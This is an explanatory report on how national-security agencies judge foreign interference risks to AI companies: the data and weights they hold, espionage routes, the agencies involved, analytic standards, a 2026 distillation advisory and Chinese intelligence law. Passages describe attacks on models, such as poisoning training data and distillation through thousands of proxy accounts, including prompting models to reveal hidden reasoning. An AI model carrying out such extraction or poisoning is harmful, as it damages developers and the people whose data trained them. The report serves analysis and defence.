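# How national-security agencies assess foreign interference in AI companies that hold sensitive training data

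## What the agencies have to judge, and who does the judging

An AI company trains its models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, on very large collections of text, images and other records. Training sets each model's weights, the numbers that determine how it answers. In the process, the company acquires information that foreign intelligence services and other outsiders would like to see, such as personal records, private conversations, clients' files and its own unpublished research. Government agencies in the United States and allied countries therefore try to judge how likely a foreign state is to gain access to such a company, how it would do so, and how much harm would follow. Detecting, assessing and stopping foreign intelligence services is called counterintelligence.

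For most of the agencies' history, the technology they guarded belonged to government laboratories and defence contractors. In 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith contrasted the Manhattan Project, secluded in the New Mexico desert, with today's AI laboratories, whose employees travel, change jobs, publish research and work with outside contractors and cloud providers. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, told the same committee that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

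### What an AI company holds

Raw training data is the bulkiest asset and, overall, the least secret, since much of it comes from the public web. The sensitive part is what the company licensed, bought or received in confidence, such as medical records, a publisher's archive or a ministry's documents. A foreign intelligence service could search this material for people worth approaching. It could also tamper with the training data. Inserting chosen examples may change how the finished model behaves, even if the service steals nothing.

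Customer conversations reveal more for the same amount of text. People ask chatbots about debts, illnesses and divorces, and engineers paste in source code. A foreign intelligence service could use those logs to identify an official in debt, or to work out what a defence ministry's programmers are building. Clients who want a model adapted to their own work also hand over fine-tuning data, a smaller set of examples of the job done properly. A bank's examples may show how it detects fraud, and an air force's may show how it schedules repairs. Anyone who stole this data would get it already sorted and labelled.

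AI companies pay outside contractors to do much of their data sorting and labelling. The contractors' workers write sample answers, grade the model's replies and tag images. The contractors' files show what the company is trying to teach its model and which requests it wants the model to refuse. Copies may be stored on the contractors' computers, which can be less secure than the company's own.

Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, train away its safeguards and search it for flaws in private, and the company cannot recall the copy. Unpublished methods include training recipes, failed experiments and tricks that make a model cheaper to build. A rival state that obtains them can close a technical gap without doing the years of work behind them, as Defense One noted.

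Officials' lists of what needs protecting differ. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump defined the "AI technology stack" to include "data pipelines and labeling systems" as well as chips, cloud services and models. Lotz's *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, said in December 2026 that foreign services were targeting the laboratories' "models, research, and people". This shorter list does not mention data by name.

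### Four routes of influence

**Intrusion from outside.** Hackers break into the company's network, or into that of a cloud provider or contractor that stores its files. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is a borderline case because the attacker gets access as a customer. Feith cited an April 2026 White House statement that foreign entities, mainly in China, had used tens of thousands of proxy accounts for distillation. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities but does not by itself give the attacker the model's training data.

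**Ownership or investment.** A shareholder with a seat on the board, even one with a minority stake, can ask for technical briefings, read plans and press for a particular supplier or partner. All of this may be lawful.

**Legal compulsion.** A government with authority over a company, its parent or its data centre can order the company to hand over what it holds, and may forbid it to tell anyone. This can happen even if the company's managers have no sympathy for the government.

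**Recruitment, coercion or placement of an employee.** A foreign service can pay an employee, threaten an employee's relative, or have someone who already works for it apply for a job. Approaches can be mundane, as in a case from a *New York Times* investigation that IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarised. An engineer in Google's AI division told the newspaper that a woman came up to him at a New York gym, claimed to be from a town near where he grew up and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her to Google's security team and later learned that she was most likely a spy.

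An operation can combine these routes. Feith listed hackers, insiders, investors, research partners, suppliers and customers as channels that China uses. A single supplier might serve as a way into the network, a source of pressure and a place to meet employees. Feith also warned against reading too much into a company's nationality. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, is Taiwanese and works closely with American firms, but it has long had a large presence in China.

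Separating the routes is still useful because each leaves different evidence. An intrusion may leave traces in computer logs, and an investment is recorded in contracts and share registers. Legal compulsion relies on a public statute, but the order itself is often secret. A recruited employee is harder to detect, since opening sensitive files may be part of that person's job.

### Interference, espionage and theft

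Foreign interference is covert, coercive or deceptive action, by or for a foreign state, to influence an organisation or gain access through it. Espionage, or secretly taking information, is one form of it. For example, a foreign intelligence service commits espionage if it bribes an employee to copy customer logs. Bribing the employee to plant doctored examples in a training set, or to steer the company away from a research project, is also interference, even though the service takes no information.

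An engineer may steal trade secrets to found a start-up or please the next employer, with no foreign state involved. The download may look the same in the company's logs as one ordered by a spy, so the distinction between ordinary theft and espionage depends on who was meant to benefit. American law makes the same distinction. To prove economic espionage under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. To prove theft of trade secrets, they must show that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner.

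Evidence of that link to a state is often missing. As of December 2026, IANS reported, prosecutors had charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly recording conversations, but not with acting for any government. He had pleaded not guilty, and they were still investigating him. When a link does exist, it may be to an actor other than China, since the *Times* investigation also pointed to Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors.

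### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security agencies commonly break a risk into three parts. Threat is an actor's intent and ability to do harm, vulnerability is the weakness the actor could use, and consequence is the harm that would follow. The US committee that reviews foreign investments has written these three parts into its regulations.

Suppose two companies each hold the same two million conversations from a health-advice chatbot, some of them with soldiers and civil servants. Company A belongs to founders who live in the country where it operates. Twelve engineers can open the raw conversations, software logs each time they do so, and a bulk export needs a second person's approval. Company B belongs to a parent company in a rival state, where the security service can demand data from any firm. Company B's four hundred employees and a labelling contractor can download everything.

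A leak would do the same harm at either company, because it would expose the same soldiers to the same blackmail. The rival service also wants both companies' conversations equally. It is better able to get Company B's, because it can order the parent company to hand them over. Company B is also more vulnerable to theft because its access rules are loose.

If the two companies exchanged access rules, and Company B kept its records under encryption keys that its parent could not reach, a bribed employee could get at the records more easily at Company A, despite its more reassuring owners. An analyst who looked only at the share register could easily rank the two companies in the wrong order.

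Some analysts write the relation as a product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

As the formula implies, the risk nearly disappears if any of the three factors is close to zero. But nobody has dependable numbers to put into it for an AI company. The factors also affect each other. A dataset that could do great harm attracts more capable spies, and an easy way in may tempt an intelligence service that would otherwise have pursued another target. In practice, agencies make a reasoned judgement about each factor and use the formula as a checklist.

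### The American agencies

The **Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)** runs counterintelligence investigations inside the United States. Its agents question witnesses, obtain warrants and make arrests, and a company that suspects a spy on its staff would normally call them. The bureau also helps write public warnings. In September 2026 it joined the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in warning about Chinese distillation of American models, as Kelley reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

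The **NSA** may learn from intercepted messages that a foreign service is interested in a company before the company notices. It also protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the White House memorandum, its AI Security Center works with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to build partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence, staging mock attacks, helping to vet personnel and securing data centres. The agency also has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

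The **Central Intelligence Agency (CIA)** gathers intelligence abroad and has no police powers at home. It can offer knowledge of what foreign laboratories and spy services are trying to obtain. According to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), one current and two former officials told *The Washington Post* that the CIA briefs the three companies on China's AI work.

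The **National Counterintelligence and Security Center** coordinates the others. It writes the national counterintelligence strategy and an assessment that ranks foreign intelligence threats, sets policy on insider risk, and advises private companies. Its parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), was considering cuts to it in 2025, according to GovExec's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025). The center still existed in September 2026.

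The **Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA)** oversees contractors that hold classified information. It inspects their premises and assesses whether foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) could affect their classified work. Contractors also tell the agency about suspicious approaches. A DCSA official quoted in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* said that staff narrow about 30,000 such contacts a year to 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity. The agency is short of staff, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in 2026 that DCSA carries out less than 40% of the contractor inspections it should.

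DCSA does not inspect AI companies that have no classified contract, however valuable their weights or customer logs may be. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said in Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) that AI companies handle technology key to defence without the security and oversight people would expect of a defence contractor.

The **Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)**, an interagency body chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national-security risk. It can act on such a risk without proof that anyone has spied. According to Feith, President Joe Biden ordered the sale of a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mine within a mile of Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming in 2024, after CFIUS found that the mine's foreign-sourced equipment could facilitate surveillance or espionage.

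The **Commerce Department** controls exports of advanced chips and other sensitive technology, including its release to foreign nationals inside the United States. It can also restrict dealings in technology from adversary states. From 2023, it ran a strike force against technology theft with the Justice Department. According to IANS, the *Times* cited six people who said the Trump administration had later disbanded the strike force, and a White House official who said the administration had taken a series of other enforcement and counterintelligence actions.

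No single body puts all this together for AI. The White House has told security agencies to help protect American models, but Defense One found that, as of July 2026, it had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it ordered for quantum research. Feith also pointed out that a start-up can become strategically important within months, and that Washington has no systematic way of noticing when that happens. Officials may find out only when the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in.

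### Allied agencies and the companies themselves

Britain's Security Service, MI5, investigates foreign spies at home, and its National Protective Security Authority advises businesses. The signals-intelligence agency GCHQ handles technical security through its National Cyber Security Centre. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service do similar work to MI5, while the Australian Signals Directorate and Canada's Communications Security Establishment correspond to GCHQ and the NSA. All three countries have their own laws for screening foreign investment.

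According to ODNI, the domestic security agencies of these countries, along with those of the United States and New Zealand, have published joint advice for technology companies called *Secure Innovation*. The American version, from October 2024, has separate guides on business travel, checks on prospective partners, and ODNI's advice for investors.

AI companies also make their own judgements. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). A company can see who opened which file and who has started working odd hours, but it usually cannot see that a foreign intelligence service is interested in one of its engineers. The agencies may know about that interest but be unable to see the file logs, which is the practical reason for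 sharing information.

### What the public can see

Most of the assessments are classified. An agency that published its evidence might reveal which messages it can read or who its source is, and the foreign intelligence service would then close the leak. Trump's AI memorandum provides for a classified annex. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies had joined the model-testing programme. The public did not know about the CIA's briefings until officials described them to the *Post*. The law keeps companies' filings with CFIUS confidential, and companies also stay silent because they worry about customers, share prices and lawsuits.

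The public record is partial, consisting of official warnings, statutes, court papers, press interviews and yearly totals. Somebody decided to release each piece, and the circumstances of the release can matter. The NSA's December statement about foreign spies appeared to respond to news reports that the agency had pressed AI laboratories to pause cryptography research, as The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) noted. The warning may still be true, but the agency had a reputation to defend when it issued it, and the reported statement gave no incidents that an outsider could check.

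Totals are also hard to interpret. DCSA identified about 2,900 attempts by foreign entities to obtain sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report, but the number of suspicious contacts reported to it fell from about 32,000 to a little over 22,000, according to IANS. Spies may have become more active, or contractors may have sent fewer but better reports. The figures also cover cleared contractors and universities, so they give no count for AI companies.

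A year without a public case of a foreign service stealing an AI company's training data is also hard to interpret. Perhaps no service tried, or one tried and the company stopped it, or one succeeded and nobody has noticed.

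## Published threat warnings and the observations behind them

A company that wants to know whether foreign spies are interested in it can usually read only what the agencies choose to publish. Their warnings range from a technical advisory that names six Chinese companies to a statement of a few sentences. American intelligence analysts follow a written standard when they make such judgements, and an outsider can use it to assess how much support the agencies give for a warning.

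### How analysts write a judgement

The standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Congress demanded checks on analysts' work in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The first version of the directive followed in 2007.

Analysts must describe the quality of their sources. They should say whether a source had direct access to the information, how old the information is, what motives the source had and whether somebody might have planted the information. Analysts must also separate information from assumptions and judgements. For example, a company's logs might show that an engineer's account downloaded 40,000 files in one night, which is information. The analyst may assume that the engineer made the downloads, and judge that the engineer is collecting files for a foreign service. If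 a hacker had made them with a stolen password, the assumption would be wrong and the judgement would lose its basis. The directive therefore asks analysts to state an assumption like this and explain what would follow if it were false.

For likelihood, analysts must choose from two fixed sets of words, which share the same ranges of probability:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
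| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" is weaker here than many readers would assume. An analyst who uses it may think there is a 45% chance of being wrong.

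Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, and is separate from likelihood. Suppose two analysts each estimate a 70% chance that a foreign service has recruited someone at a laboratory. The first has intercepted messages and two informants who do not know each other, while the second has a rumour from one informant. Both would write "likely", but the first could report higher confidence, and one new fact could change the second's estimate a lot. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It does not define high, moderate or low confidence, and agencies have used the terms inconsistently.

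Analysts must also consider other explanations, tell readers when a judgement has changed, and keep policy preferences out of their conclusions. An analyst who suspects political pressure can report it to an independent ombuds.

The directive applies to the intelligence community, which includes the NSA and the FBI's intelligence staff but not CISA, and it exempts purely law-enforcement information. A cybersecurity advisory also differs from an intelligence estimate because its main purpose is to help companies defend themselves. A public warning may therefore fall short of the standard without breaking any rule, but the standard's questions about sources, assumptions and alternatives are still the right ones to ask about it.

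### The September 2026 advisory

The most detailed public warning about AI companies is the joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies wrote that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, from American models since at least late 2024. The models included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The accusations differ from company to company:

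| Company | Period | American models | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, from all four developers | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Eighteen listed, including Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Programming, customer service and images |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and programming in M2 |
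| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 versions | Programming and agent tasks in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

According to the agencies, the companies disguised their requests by spreading them over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers. Some of the resellers were unofficial proxies that let customers get around American companies' geographic restrictions.

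SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and sets of thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. The agencies reported that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. They took this as a sign that the company was watching for releases and had its systems ready.

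American developers had already made similar accusations. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026). That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach alone. If use was spread at all evenly, the accounts were probably identified by what they had in common rather than by the volume of each. Lawfare noted that Google had reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini. In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

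In the White House's April 2026 warning, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said distillation let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

These warnings may share a source, in which case they don't independently confirm the same events. SecureWorld noted that the agencies pointed to the industry's own disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. If the agencies' counts came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs, the advisory repeats those companies' evidence with official backing. It would add independent evidence only where the agencies had intercepts, informants or records of their own.

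### Why distillation takes abilities rather than records

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains that a model trained on another model's responses gains some of that model's abilities, because the responses reflect them. Someone distilling a model this way can target a particular skill by choosing what to ask and how often. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and some sell tools that let customers do the same.

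Suppose an American company trained a model on a hospital's files, and a rival asked the model 100,000 questions about chest pain. A model trained on the newly written answers might become good at telling a heart attack from indigestion, but the rival would still not have the hospital's files. The answers reflect general patterns the company's model learned from many patients, much as a doctor's advice draws on past cases without naming anyone.

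There are exceptions, because models sometimes reproduce passages they have memorised. An attacker can deliberately search for such passages, but would need to ask different questions from someone distilling the model, and would value exact copies of records more than good explanations. OffSeq, a site that tracks security threats, includes one measure against this in its summary of the agencies' advice, which is to add calibrated noise to a model's outputs to protect sensitive training data.

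A model's step-by-step reasoning is the closest thing to a company secret in the advisory. Providers often hide it from customers, and the agencies accused DeepSeek of prompting models to describe it anyway. Another model trained on this reasoning can learn methods as well as answers. However, the model generates this text on request, and it does not come from the company's files or training set.

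The American provider can log every question a distiller asks, and a few million questions may also reveal what the distiller's own model cannot yet do.

The activity the advisory describes therefore poses little risk to a person whose medical records helped train an American model. It harms the American developers, which lose part of their lead, and the US government if it depends on that lead.

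### How far the observations support the accusations

A provider's logs can show that thousands of accounts paid in similar ways and asked similar questions, but logs alone can't show what the customer did with the answers. To establish that Moonshot AI used Claude Fable 5's responses to train Kimi-K3, the agencies would need further evidence, such as an insider's account, intercepted messages or a close resemblance between the two models' outputs, and they may well have it. SecureWorld mentions a description of how StepFun organised pools of employees' accounts, which seems to come from inside the company, although a provider might also work it out from logs. In their account of who was responsible, the agencies state the training uses as facts, without saying how likely they are or describing the sources.

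The dates in the DeepSeek accusation also need explaining. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025 but kept updating both of its models during the year, so the agencies may have meant later versions, or they may have given the wrong end date. The mismatch does not show that the accusation is false, but Directive 203 calls for internally consistent products, and a reader cannot tell which DeepSeek model was allegedly distilled from which American one.

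Moonshot AI's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so using it required no deception. The list also includes one Google model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as Nano Banana. The remaining entries could still be correct, but the number of models on the list is a poor measure of how much Moonshot AI took.

Some of the suspicious traffic may have been ordinary use. The agencies reported that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and check the company's software. Programmers in China who cannot buy an American subscription may also use the same proxies as a distiller, and their shared accounts would look odd in the logs too. Ordinary use cannot easily account for millions of queries on a single topic, but it could inflate a total that counts all traffic through a proxy. The public figures do not separate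 ordinary use from distillation.

The agencies' largest claim, inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, is that distillation forms the core of the six companies' development strategy. But DeepSeek's technical report gives 14.8 trillion tokens for V3's main training run, and ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. Volume is a crude measure, since a small set of excellent worked answers late in training can improve a model a great deal. The agencies offered no comparison of the same model trained with and without the American responses, which would be needed to determine how much distillation contributed.

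The agencies had stronger support for calling DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's own report says the figure also excludes earlier research and experiments. However, SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies did not offer an independent estimate of the true cost.

The advisory is most cautious about the Chinese government's role. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as Directive 203 defines it, they put the chance that Beijing knew at between 55% and 80%. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of either in the document. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of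 U.S. AI models* attributes a stronger claim to the agencies, that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice without directing it. Fox News reported that Anthropic, which had seen the traffic on its own systems, said it had no evidence of direct coordination by the Chinese government.

Foreign interference is, by definition, an act by or for a foreign state. A company that breaks a supplier's terms of use to improve its own product does not meet that definition merely because officials know about it. On the public evidence, the advisory describes commercial copying that may serve the Chinese state's interests.

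### What the agencies advised, and who objected

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies look for abnormal accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately reaches its usage limit. They also recommended that the companies share information with cloud providers and resellers, because a campaign spread over five firms may look harmless to each one. Finally, they recommended subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, so that the copied material is less useful.

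The third step drew criticism. According to SecureWorld, the agencies advised companies to inform safety researchers whose answers they altered, but not suspected distillers, who would switch to another route if they knew. A bank that suddenly sends a million similar questions may look much like a distiller. The Next Web noted that an ordinary customer mistaken for one gets worse answers and has no way of knowing it.

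Other objections came from inside the American industry. In July 2026, before the advisory appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. According to Caixin Global, the signatories called distillation an essential technique and urged officials not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection. They also had commercial interests at stake, since several of them sell chips, host other developers' models or release their own. CyberScoop reported that the American developers complaining about copying face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers over the material they trained on.

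China's embassy in Washington called the accusations an attack on the country's progress in AI, and Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Neither the embassy nor the ministry addressed particular accounts or dates, so their replies do little to test the agencies' evidence. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

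The government had several reasons to publish. A reseller that ignores a complaint from Anthropic may listen to the FBI, and a cloud provider may find it easier to close an account when it can cite an official advisory. The document also gives officials a public basis for penalties. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published a proposal for escalating measures, including export restrictions and sanctions, and The Next Web expected a debate about sanctions to follow. These motives give the agencies a reason to present the strongest version of the accusations, though they don't make the accusations less likely to be true.

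### Warnings without cases

In December 2026, the NSA stated that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI laboratories' models, research and people. This statement is closer to this report's subject than the distillation advisory because it concerns intelligence services rather than competitors, and employees as well as software. The agency presented the claim as fact, without a likelihood word, and named no country. "Targeting" could mean sending an engineer a friendly message on a networking site or stealing a model's weights.

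In the rest of the statement, Lotz reported, the NSA denied that it was slowing down technology and said that its work with the laboratories would let them develop "at full speed". DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA needed to justify its presence in private laboratories that week, and a foreign threat was a good justification. Prosecutors' cases against AI company employees give some independent support to the NSA's claim of a foreign threat, though only a few allege a link to a foreign intelligence service.

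At the House Intelligence Committee's hearing on 21 July 2026, the witnesses focused mostly on the agencies' own performance. H.R. McMaster, a retired general and Trump's former national security adviser, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". He blamed the shift of resources after September 11 to counterterrorism and away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said that the range of targets had widened to include private companies. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that many individual states were poorly equipped to deal with Chinese spying.

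The four witnesses Defense One quoted were all former officials, so they were freer to criticise than a serving director would be, but they may not have seen current intelligence. Some also had other arguments to make. Buchanan, for instance, used the hearing to attack the Trump administration's looser rules on chip exports to China. The published account includes no case or count from an AI company. The witnesses' testimony is better evidence of how the agencies spent their time and money, which McMaster had seen from the White House, than of how many spies have reached the laboratories.

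The CIA's briefings to AI laboratories suggest that the government has more specific information than it publishes. Stan (2026), in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, summarised the *Washington Post*'s account of a new CIA unit that tells laboratories which American technologies Chinese intelligence is seeking and where China's AI work is advancing or struggling. Two of the *Post*'s sources named Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI as recipients, in addition to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The newspaper could not confirm which companies took part or how detailed the briefings were.

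Warning a company that a foreign service wants its chip designs is ordinary counterintelligence, but telling it that a Chinese competitor cannot get a training method to work could save it months of research. Sharing that kind of information appears to break with a long-standing policy against giving American firms foreign trade secrets for competitive advantage, according to the *Post* report quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). Mao accused American agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing other countries' trade secrets. She gave no examples in the remarks Stan reported, but the United States has long used the policy she was attacking to distinguish its own spying from China's. That distinction becomes harder to defend if the CIA does pass on rivals' technical secrets.

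The briefings also make the laboratories less independent as sources. A company may report suspicious accounts to the government, receive classified warnings in return and then describe the threat in public with greater certainty. An outsider would see warnings from both the company and the government, each based partly on the other's information.

### Annual assessments and advice to companies

The agencies' regular public assessments cover whole countries and rarely contain much about a single industry. In March 2025 the US intelligence community judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. On Directive 203's scale, that means a probability of at least 95%. The judgement needs little secret evidence, since Beijing published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. This ambition gives Chinese services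 a motive to spy on American laboratories, but it does not show how often they try or succeed.

Britain and Australia have given figures. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2025 that the service was investigating 35% more people for involvement in state threats than a year earlier. That figure covers all hostile states and all kinds of target. The number of people investigated can also rise because a service has more staff or broader legal powers, and Britain passed a new National Security Act in 2023.

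Mike Burgess, then head of the Australian security service ASIO, estimated that espionage cost Australia A$12.5 billion in the 2023–24 financial year. That total combined losses from known incidents with the cost of countering and responding to spies, so it would rise if companies spent more on security, even if spies stole nothing more.

Dan Rogers, director of the Canadian intelligence service CSIS, said in November 2025 that it had warned several Canadian companies about would-be customers in Europe that were fronts for Russian agents. The case shows how one method works and what sales teams can look for, but not how many other front companies went unnoticed.

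The heads of these services have an interest in publicising threats, because their speeches also help them recruit staff, encourage tip-offs and justify their budgets. They also know about operations that they cannot describe. Outsiders cannot reliably correct for both this incentive and the missing information, but they can at least question a count with a stated definition or a case with a named method.

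A company with a valuable dataset would have good reason to follow the joint *Secure Innovation* advice even if it doubted every estimate of the foreign threat. The recommended measures address vulnerability and consequence, and they protect against dishonest competitors as well as spies. The security chiefs of the five countries behind the advice launched its principles together in California in October 2023. They told young technology companies to learn about the threats, then to secure their working environment, products, partnerships and growth. In practice, a start-up would put a senior person in charge of security, list the assets whose loss would harm it most, and find out who is behind an investor before sharing technical plans.

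## Foreign AI services: home-country law and technical inspection

The September 2026 advisory concerned Chinese companies that drew on American models. A Chinese chatbot with customers in Seoul or Prague raises a different problem, because customers send their conversations directly to the company, and a Chinese intelligence service may only have to ask the company for them. Agencies assess this risk by reading the home country's laws and inspecting the service to find out what data it collects and where that data goes.

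DeepSeek is the best-documented case. Its privacy policy stated that it stored user data on servers in China (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*). Within weeks of the release of its R1 model in January 2025, data protection authorities in nearly every major EU country had opened inquiries, and security agencies and legislatures in several countries soon acted too.

### The argument from compulsion

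Most of the security agencies relied on the same argument:

1. The Chinese state can order a company to help its intelligence services.
2. The company cannot refuse.
3. The company cannot tell anyone about the order.
4. The company holds the data.
5. The data is therefore within the state's reach.

The conclusion is about what the state is able to do, and could be true even if no official had ever contacted DeepSeek.

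For the first step, agencies usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 gives the intelligence services the power to ask for that help. Article 16 allows their officers to enter restricted places, question people and read or collect files. The Chinese verb in Article 14, *yaoqiu*, can mean "request" or "require". The translation in the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* uses "request", while the summary in China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020) uses "require". The choice makes little practical difference because Article 7 makes cooperation a duty.

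Article 35 of China's 2021 Data Security Law obliges organisations to cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime, although officials must first go through what the law calls strict approval procedures. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). Article 36 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center noted in *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023) that the law puts Beijing in a position to refuse foreign governments' requests. A German court seeking DeepSeek's access logs to see who had read a customer's conversations might therefore never get them.

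The second step is harder to establish from the text alone. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist on China's security services, analysed the intelligence law for Lawfare in 2017. According to his essay, reprinted by WITA as *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, the law lets the authorities detain or prosecute anyone who "obstructs" intelligence work, but it does not define obstruction or distinguish it from simply failing to help. A manager who refused a request could not know in advance whether the refusal would count as obstruction.

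Because of the third step, secrecy, DeepSeek would have to keep quiet about any order it received. Its silence is therefore not evidence either way, and a public assurance that it had received no order would be weak evidence.

### Lawyers' disagreements and Beijing's denials

Tanner read the law broadly, noting that it ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" idea of national security, which could cover almost any political, economic or technological matter. NCSC went further on who must help, writing that the law creates responsibilities for foreign as well as Chinese companies. But its two-page summary carries a notice that nobody should rely on it for legal analysis.

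The best-known narrow reading came from Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, in a 2018 declaration that Huawei submitted to the US telecommunications regulator. The firm's lawyers argued that Chinese law did not authorise the government to make Huawei plant backdoors or listening devices in its equipment, and that the intelligence law did not reach the company's subsidiaries abroad. Defenders of this reading stress the phrase "in accordance with law" and Article 8, which requires the intelligence services to respect the rights of individuals and organisations.

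Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that these arguments missed the practical question of whether a Chinese company could defy the Communist Party and expect a court to protect it. He thought it could not. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, who has criticised exaggerated accounts of the law, titled a 2024 essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*.

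If Clarke is right, the compulsion argument is sound, but the law usually cited for it hardly matters. Chinese companies would have been open to the same pressure before 2017, and repealing Article 7 would not make DeepSeek safe. The argument then depends on evidence of how the Chinese state treats companies, which is harder to put into a government warning than the text of a statute.

The law's reach abroad causes more confusion. Article 7 requires citizens to cooperate but does not specify where the duty applies. Article 10 contains the phrase "domestically and abroad", but this describes where the intelligence services may operate. In an exchange recorded by openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of Parliament quoted both articles to support the claim that the law compels all Chinese nationals "at home and abroad" to cooperate. Article 16 would not make it lawful for Chinese officers to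 search a flat in Toronto, though they could visit the tenant's parents in Wuhan.

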